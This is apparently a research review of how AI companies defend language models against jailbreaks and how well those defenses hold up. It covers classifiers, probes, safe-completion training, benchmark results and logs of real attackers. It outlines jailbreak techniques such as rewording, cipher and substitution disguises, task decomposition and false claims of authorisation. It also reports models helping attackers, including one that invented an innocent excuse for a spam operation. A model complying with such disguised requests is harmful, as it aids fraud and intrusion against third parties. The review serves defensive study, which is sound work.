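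*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent successor, SENTINEL, which examines the request and the reply together. It picks out passages in the two that are close in meaning, on the assumption that these reveal the user's real aim. It then measures how far those passages lie along the model's refusal direction, the internal signal that Arditi and colleagues identified, and stops the reply if the score is too high. On small open models, this held attack success to around 5% or less. The cut-off is two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, so by design it blocks about 2.5% of them, which would be a serious drawback for a large public service.

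### Training the model to limit its answer

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to train models to do this kind of analysis. The model learns the text of OpenAI's safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant rules, and records its reasoning and answer. A judge model discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, with the rules removed from the requests, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. A further round of training rewards it for complying or refusing correctly.

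OpenAI's o1 models balanced refusing jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o did, according to the original research paper as quoted in the Chinese-language *LLMs之o3*. But a model can reason about the rules and still reach the wrong conclusion, as o1-preview often did with requests reworded in the past tense.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the basic weakness is a yes-or-no decision that depends on the user's apparent intent. They show o3 fully answering a technical question in neutral wording, then refusing a blunter version that asks for exactly the same information. Their alternative, safe completion, trains the model to be as helpful as it can without giving an unsafe answer. During reinforcement learning, one model scores each answer for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1:

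*reward = helpfulness × safety*

Suppose the tutor's full solution scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety because it breaks the homework rule, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a good hint might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The tutor therefore learns to give the hint, and a better cover story doesn't make the full solution safer.

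OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The main test became whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a model can give a general overview of a crime but not detailed, actionable help. The model should still refuse even the overview if the user states a harmful aim. A user who hides that aim can get the overview but shouldn't get the details.

The researchers tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They first compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer. Answers to openly malicious requests were about as safe with either training, apart from a small decline for illicit activities. The researchers also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, with o3, which didn't. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use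 prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5's failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. These prompts came from ordinary traffic, not from a search for wordings that get past safeguards, so the results don't show how well safe completion resists persistent rewording.

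Later work still tries to offer useful alternatives, sometimes alongside a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and safer suggestions without changing which requests it refuses.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A separate classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so it avoids the conflict that makes models open to persuasion. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two such classifiers for Anthropic, one to check requests and one to check replies.

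They started with a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A maths tutor's constitution might restrict finished homework answers and permit explanations of factorising. The permitted list is needed to train the classifier not to block acceptable content.

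A model without refusal training then writes requests and replies for each category. To get more examples, Anthropic has models translate and paraphrase these and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and it uses another automated process to generate new attacks. The classifiers are therefore trained on the same restricted content in many wordings, which should make them rely less on alarming words. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

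The reply classifier updates its score after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. It stops the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold. In a test on about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, harmful information got out before the block in 1.17% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues first built a deliberately strict prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

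That prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, too much for practical use. The two main strategies in the highest-scoring reports were rewording requests to sound harmless and getting the model to give very long answers. The researchers think both mostly exploited the automated grader, and that its scores overstated how useful the answers were.

They also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards running:

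| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and request classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Even so, trained refusal stopped very little of what remained, and the classifiers stopped most of it.

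A more practical version, built to block chemical-weapons information, cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, with a larger increase on chemistry questions, and used 23.7% more computing power. The human testers had not attacked this version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that bug-bounty participants had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers.

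Incomplete protection may still do a lot against long tasks. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process in which every step must succeed, with a 95% chance per step for someone who gets full detail and 50% for someone who gets half. They assume that a skilled attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest:

*chance of success per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77*

The chance of completing all 50 steps is about 8% with an unprotected model (0.95^50) and about two in a million with the safeguards (0.77^50). Real steps aren't independent, and people can ask again when a step fails, so the safeguards' true benefit would be smaller.

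### Why the answer is harder to disguise

Rewording changes the request, but a useful answer still has to contain the restricted content. A classifier that reads the answer can look for the dimensions without assessing whether the student's story about the garden is true.

This argument weakens when the user can get the model to disguise the answer too. The student might tell the tutor to replace each number with the name of a fruit. A program that reads only the reply can't interpret "apple by pear", but the student has the key. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could use this kind of substitution against the first generation of classifiers, and could also scatter the pieces of a request through a longer text and have the model reassemble them.

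Such disguises make it harder for the model to answer well. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack of this kind and 49% under another. By Nikolić and colleagues' formula, the jailbreak tax was 56% for the first attack and 34% for the second. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this variation because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

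The argument is also weaker for dual-use content. A teacher's answer key and a student's finished homework can be identical, so reading the answer doesn't show which one the tutor has produced. Checking answers works best for content that very few people have a good reason to request. If a user splits a task into harmless parts, there may be nothing to block in any single answer.

### Cheaper checks and internal probes

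Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which processes the request and reply together, including the student's instruction about fruit and the answer to it. This made the system harder to bypass, but the classifiers used 50% more compute.

To use less compute, they added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The first check can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't block anything by itself. In this version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, except that its first check only tests whether the exchange is about biology.

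The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model has already computed while processing the text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

Training a probe is difficult because a harmful reply can begin harmlessly. If every word of such a reply counted equally, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the points where the probe's scores for harm are highest, and average its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. In Chua and colleagues' tests, the harmfulness signal returned too late for the model to change course, but a probe can still stop the reply.

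When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

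| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds far less computation than the 2025 version, about 1% compared with 23.7%, according to Anthropic. False refusals improved less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The 87% drop it reports is from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%, but the first-generation system's rate was only 0.073% in the newer comparison, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

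The gain in security is also uncertain because the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers in the bounty programme for the two-classifier version had also found none, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

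### Sorting requests by risk

Chemical-weapons instructions have few legitimate users, but much of cybersecurity is dual use. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 therefore sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic describes as follows.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
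| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

The categories depend mainly on the activity and how much it would help an attacker compared with a defender. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful uses in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A classifier can't check either from the conversation, so it blocks both kinds of use. Inventing a good purpose therefore helps much less, since even a true one isn't enough. A successful rewording has to make the activity itself look like something else.

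Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find the rest. As other models improve, Fable 5 will therefore be allowed to find more flaws. This rule is hard to apply to a request, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

Anthropic handles uncertain cases with a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. The tutor's answer checker could add a margin by blocking any reply that gives a garden's dimensions. This would catch more disguised homework, but it would also block the permitted practice problem whose answer is 6 by 8. With a wide margin, a reworded request has to look clearly safe, not just ambiguous, to get through. Fable 5's margin is wider than those of Anthropic's earlier models.

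That choice inconveniences honest users, but the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 reduces the inconvenience. A programmer with an innocent question can still get an answer, without the system giving Fable 5's greater ability to someone who was seeking it.

### Which layers fail most often

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to find the weakest layer of safeguards in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reworded 81 harmful requests to try to get past four kinds of check: on the request's wording, the request's purpose, the answer's wording and the answer's purpose. This gave 3,312 tests.

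A judge model scored each reply 0 for a refusal, one-third for a partial leak, two-thirds for revealing most of the information and 1 for full compliance. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of replies that complied fully, and the second is the average score as a percentage.

| Check under test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
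| Wording of the request | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Disguising the words barely helped, and altering the spelling made the models refuse more often. Giving the request a harmless purpose raised the average score much more, but it rarely produced full compliance from GPT-5 or Claude. Some of GPT-5's partial answers may be the limited help that safe-completion training encourages. The judge was given only the general category of harm, not the original request, so it couldn't properly check whether an answer still supplied what that request had asked for.

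The tests aimed at the answer scored highest, but they also gave the request a harmless purpose. Their scores therefore measure the combined effect of two changes and are not clear evidence against checking answers. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju inferred the layers from the models' replies and couldn't observe which checks were running. They also didn't test whether a separate classifier would have caught the successful attacks. Their results are good evidence that these models handle disguised purposes much worse than disguised words, but weak evidence about classifiers built to read the whole exchange.

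## Has rewording become less effective?

Rewording has become less effective against the best-defended commercial models. Automated searches that once succeeded on most requests now fail on most of them, and experts have needed hours to find a working method, which once took minutes. But some leading models were still easy to jailbreak in July 2026, and one new Anthropic model resisted persuasion much less well than its predecessor. Companies improved several safeguards at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to classifiers.

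### Older and newer models compared

For *JailMeter*, published in July 2026, researchers wrote 60 harmful questions and applied 11 published jailbreak methods to each. They tested four Llama models and eight GPT models, and counted a success only when the reply fully answered the original question. Success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a single family. The researchers attribute the decline to better safety training.

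Rewording had low success rates on some small models because they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts and gave incoherent or off-topic replies. Larger models understood the same prompts and could answer properly when they didn't refuse. Several methods also did much worse than in their original reports because the rewritten questions had drifted from what the user originally wanted.

The judge, a small model trained for the task, matched human judgments on 95% of 330 test replies, so judging errors probably don't explain the trend. But the strict standard may exaggerate the trend, because a newer model that gives only partial help counts as having resisted, even if that help is useful.

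*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with attacks that adapt to refusals. The same study found low success rates for single-attempt persuasion. AI4I (2026), the Italian institute where Franco heads the AI security lab, published the first version on 15 June 2026. That version covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1.

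An open model with its refusals removed reworded 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the reply harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with a whole search counting as one attempt.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
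| Repeated rewording (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The PAIR tests covered only some of the requests, so that row is less reliable. These rates are still far below earlier ones, such as TAP's 60% on Claude 3 Opus. Some of the difference comes from how the tests were run. Franco ran TAP for three rounds, where the original test allowed ten, and the panel judged strictly, confirming only 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes on Opus 4.8.

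On both Fable models, just over half of TAP's successful attacks came at the first step, and far fewer came at the third. Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models.

Fable 5.1 is the main exception to the decline. Across the two methods that Franco used on all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. A newer open model did the rewording for Fable 5.1 and may have been better at it, so Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The ranking also depends partly on how many judges' votes count as a success. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes were enough.

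Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts and returned nothing for the rest, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91% and Fable 5.1 to 76%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). Persuasion rates still differed widely, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 therefore resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it replied less often, but it resisted persuasion better even when it did reply.

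OpenAI's models show a similar decline. In a follow-up test on GPT-5.6 Sol, *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) found that four older methods either succeeded on at most 3.8% of requests or failed to get past the filters in front of the model. A newer method still partly worked.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and over 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

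Part of that increase may come from fixing a single known weakness. The expert used an already public weakness on the first system but needed a new jailbreak for the second. Fixing the public weakness would have made the test take longer even if the second system resisted unfamiliar attacks no better than the first.

AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so there was little of the accuracy loss that Nikolić and colleagues measured for some automated methods.

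Biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that AISI's red team, which Davies leads, needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours among recent models from different companies.

The newest figures are for cybersecurity. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the lab's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, probably GPT-5.5, in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied.

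The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

These cybersecurity figures can't be used to extend the biology trend, but they may still reflect progress if cybersecurity used to be among the subjects that took only minutes to jailbreak. Jailbreak times also depend on the testers' skill. Davies's team uses software that can send thousands of prompts automatically, and if the team's tools improve as fast as the safeguards do, the time to a jailbreak will stay the same.

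### Models that are still easy to jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' models and provides the clearest evidence that the decline isn't general. In tests for the safety research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026, the researchers combined 67 publicly known or easily found techniques into 1,000 random variants, plus 500 that an experienced tester chose. They counted a variant as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cybersecurity.

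| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Grok 4.5 was not clearly more resistant than Grok 4.3. The expert found no universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5, compared with ten in Grok 4.3, but found as many or more in the other four subjects. Resistance was much more closely related to which company made a model than to the model's age.

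Jailbreaks may exist even where the count is zero. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with these methods would cost at least $14,000. Finding none among 1,000 random variants is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. Since the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, hundreds of thousands could work.

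The automated judges also missed 23.6% of successes, but wrongly accepted only 2.3% of failures. If those misses were spread evenly, a variant that worked on 95% of requests would measure at about 73% and fall below the 75% threshold. This makes the high counts for Grok and Gemini more convincing, but the zeros are weaker evidence because the judges may have missed variants that worked.

More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the target's replies, because they were too expensive to run on this scale. These methods worked best in Franco's tests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

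Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have improved less. A user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. Davies estimated these models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Intent laundering succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on a group of models, some of which were open-weight and none of which had Fable 5's classifiers.

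### The dispute over Fable 5

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said the method used several AI agents and extracted useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots to support the claim.

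Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In its view, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, such as developing biological weapons or carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed into continuing after a refusal, and that this doesn't disable the separate classifiers. It added that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the posted answers, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

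Both sides could be right about different safeguards. Trained refusal is meant to stop some requests, so talking a model out of refusing them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. But that doesn't mean the classifiers failed or that anyone gained a dangerous ability. Screenshots are poor evidence of either. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a screenshot may not show which model wrote the answer, and it can't show how much the answer added to anyone's ability to do harm.

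Anthropic has an interest in a narrow definition, and its finding that no one had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content came from its own review. Still, asking whether an answer provides meaningful help is reasonable when the concern is serious harm. That question is less suitable for subjects such as psychological manipulation, where Anthropic's strongest classifiers may not apply and trained refusal may be the main protection. In Franco's later tests, requests of that kind succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1.

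### Why the results differ

The results conflict less once the details of each test are set side by side.

| Result | Safeguards tested | Subject | Age of models | Judge | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JailMeter*: lower rates on newer models | Mainly trained refusal | Six kinds of harm | Several generations | One model, full answers only | 11 published methods |
| Franco: 2.7% to 8.2% | Models without a full set of production filters | Ten kinds of harm | 2026 | Four of five models | A short search and one persuasive rewording |
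| UK AISI: 10 minutes, then over 7 hours | All layers together | Biological misuse | 2024 to 2025 | Experts, comparing answers with an unprotected model's | As many as needed |
| Timm and colleagues: none to hundreds | Whatever each company ran for developers | Weapons and cybersecurity | Leading models of mid-2026 | Three automated checks | 1,500 fixed variants |
| Golchin and Wetter: 90% to 100% | Mainly trained refusal | General harmful requests | Mostly since replaced | GPT-5.1 | Several rounds of rewording |
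| Pliny's claim: success on Fable 5 | Trained refusal, according to Anthropic | Several, including chemistry | Days after release | Pliny, disputed by Anthropic | Not reported |

Golchin and Wetter's success rates are high partly because they tested weaker safeguards, let a model keep rewording its failed attempts, and relied on a single judge. AISI's experts could also keep trying, but they faced every layer of safeguards at once on a heavily defended subject. They still succeeded, though it took hours.

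The number of tries explains why AISI found a jailbreak in every system while Timm and colleagues found none in four models. AISI could invent new attacks for a particular target, while Timm and colleagues sent the same fixed variants to every model. A fixed set measures how well a model resists familiar attacks, and an expert search measures how much work it takes to find a new one. Neither measures how likely an ordinary person's rewording is to work.

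The age of the models does not fully explain these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were their companies' leading models when Timm and colleagues tested them, and both were easy to jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues wrote half of their requests so that a harmless purpose would be hard to invent, whereas many everyday requests could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Their results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore better evidence about weapons instructions than about questions with many legitimate uses.

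### What caused the decline?

Companies introduced classifiers while they were also improving safety training and fixing known weaknesses. UK AISI attributes the progress it measured to all three. None of the comparisons in the table changes one safeguard while holding the others constant, so they can't show how much classifiers contributed.

Sharma and colleagues replayed the same prompts about chemical weapons with and without classifiers, which isolated the classifiers' effect in one of Anthropic's systems. But those classifiers look for restricted content, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of judging a user's intent. Zhang and colleagues did isolate that effect by testing intention analysis, but on older models and mostly against attacks that couldn't adapt to the defence.

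Both experiments show that a safeguard can work, but not how much of the difference between an older commercial system and a newer one came from it.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that classifiers sometimes provide protection that trained refusal does not. OpenAI tested the model's own replies to biology requests, without counting the separate monitors. The share of safe replies to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3%, and the share for dual-use requests fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. The share of harmless requests that the model answered properly rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

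With the same release, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal signals and can pause a reply for another check on whether it is harmful. On a deliberately difficult test set, the full monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol resists reworded biology requests better than GPT-5.5 did, better refusal training is therefore unlikely to be the reason. But these figures don't compare how often attacks succeed with and without the new classifiers.

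OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the increase to new techniques for training the model itself. It also reports that Astra gave fewer unnecessary refusals in a separate test of challenging requests, so the model hadn't simply become stricter about everything. Training can evidently produce a large improvement without a better classifier.

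Franco's results by subject are consistent with either explanation. On cybersecurity requests, success fell from 9.24% for Opus 4.8 to 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic built classifiers for that subject, which may explain why success was low there even though Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade overall. But Franco didn't test the models without the classifiers, and training aimed at cybersecurity could have had the same effect.

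Some of the decline probably comes from companies learning to stop particular attacks. Developers can train on published methods and block prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues rewrote the techniques they collected because they expected exact copies to work less well. OpenAI has strengthened its monitors by testing them against universal jailbreaks that AISI found, and it retests new models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Companies can also use known attacks to improve their classifiers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of classifiers from the effect of training on those attacks.

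That kind of progress is useful, since many people will copy a known method and few will invent one. But it makes old methods a poor test of how a model will handle new ones. This progress could most easily explain the decline in *JailMeter* and the low rates for fixed disguises in Franco's study. It is less likely to explain AISI's results, because AISI's experts can look for new methods when the known ones fail.

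Better general reasoning is a weaker explanation. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Panfilov and colleagues, however, found that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak, though heavy safety training could outweigh ability. Reasoning may help a model apply its safety training, but Timm and colleagues' results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that it doesn't guarantee resistance, since both models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

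Account bans might matter more in practice than these studies suggest. OpenAI expects that someone seeking serious biological help would need repeated, tailored advice, so frequent refusals or a ban could stop them even if an occasional rewording worked. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A success rate doesn't capture either effect. To measure them, testers would have to use ordinary accounts and record how many attempts they could make before the company restricted or closed the accounts.

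## What do people who misuse models actually do?

People who misuse models mostly tell simple lies. In the cases that security researchers and AI companies have published, attackers claim to own a system, to have permission to test it, or to be taking part in a hacking competition, and the model often complies. None of these cases resemble the automated rewording loops that researchers test.

### Logs that attackers left exposed

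The most detailed record is *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security research group, Talos. AI coding tools leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run, and Talos gathered logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake, and most of the models involved were closed. Talos had "a significant corpus" but gives no total. It gives session counts for three of its cases (2, 5 and 64).

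Talos found that a plain claim of permission was usually enough, and it found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Many attackers said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, and others described the work as a competition or a bug bounty (where a company pays outsiders to report security flaws). Some split a task across sessions, as in a decomposition attack.

Golchin and Wetter argued that people with bad intentions rarely use openly alarming language. These logs only partly support this claim. Most of the attackers added a false context to their requests but did little to clean up the wording. One first claimed to be testing a home network's defences, then called the tests attacks.

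The closest match to prompt laundering is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins from start to finish without human help. Its operators gave instructions in neutral terms and divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia. Because the operators both used neutral wording and divided the tasks, it is unclear from this case how much the wording contributed.

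One Russian-speaking fraudster saved a false claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session. The fraudster then used the model to build a chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency. Laboratory tests usually count attempts per request, but here one false claim could apply to any number of requests.

### What the models refused and what the attackers got

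Four of the Talos cases show how much the outcomes varied.

| Attacker | Cover story | What the model refused | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding targets with traffic | Testing a home network | Further work, after it had built the basic tool | A working tool that the builder struggled to maintain |
| Operator of a bulk-mail service | Writing to former users | Nothing, after it dropped an early objection | A mass-mailing system with persistent faults |
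| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Owning the site | Running one exploit on a live site; making a form to steal passwords | A password-guessing tool that tried about 1.9 million passwords without success |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Hacking competition | No refusal reported | Recordings from live cameras, but no control of the server |

In the bulk-mail case, the model first objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator replied that the recipients had once used the same service, the model dropped its objection. The names of the mailing lists suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but the model made up an innocent explanation that the operator hadn't offered. It gave one unverified claim more weight than the warning signs, which were all still in the conversation. Meincke and colleagues' persuasion experiments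 had found that models respond to social cues, but this operator needed only a factual claim that the model couldn't check.

The cases Talos describes show safeguards having mixed effects, although it concludes that they accomplished little even when they engaged. The traffic-flooding tool's builder already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but understood little about programming and depended on the model for repairs. Once the model began to object, the builder had to keep arguing with it. In some of the bug-hunting cases, users often faced requests for proof of permission, although repeating their claim to have it was sometimes enough to get the model to continue.

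How much a model helps depends heavily on the person using it. Talos found that novices could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but had trouble improving them. Experts built effective systems for breaking into networks or finding previously unknown flaws. A French-speaking operator fell between these groups, using AI to turn public research on a known flaw into a tool for stealing passwords and keys. The tool's target list contained 9,180 internet hosts, and the files Talos recovered held data from 54 targets. Talos has none of the operator's conversations with the model, so it is unclear whether the model refused any requests.

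The logs are weak evidence about the newest safeguards. Talos names the coding tools but not the versions of the models behind them, and Fable 5 came out only two months before Talos published its analysis. Claiming to have permission should help much less against Fable 5's classifiers, which block even authorised break-in tests.

### What the developers report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) gives the clearest example of an attacker rewording a refused request. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would be unsafe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, in which entrants break into practice systems, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the real system.

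The attacker seemed to learn from this. According to Google, the same pretext appeared over several weeks in requests about phishing and exploitation. This is a simple, manual version of the feedback that PAIR and TAP automate, except that the attacker reused one successful story and did not need to search for others.

Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real competitor. It closed the attacker's accounts and says it strengthened its classifiers and the model.

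The same report describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that met refusals while researching malware. Its members claimed to be students finishing a university project or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google doesn't specify which refused answers these stories obtained, but it says that the group moved from public tools to custom malware and that Gemini helped with the research. Asking a company's model for help can also expose an attacker. This group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

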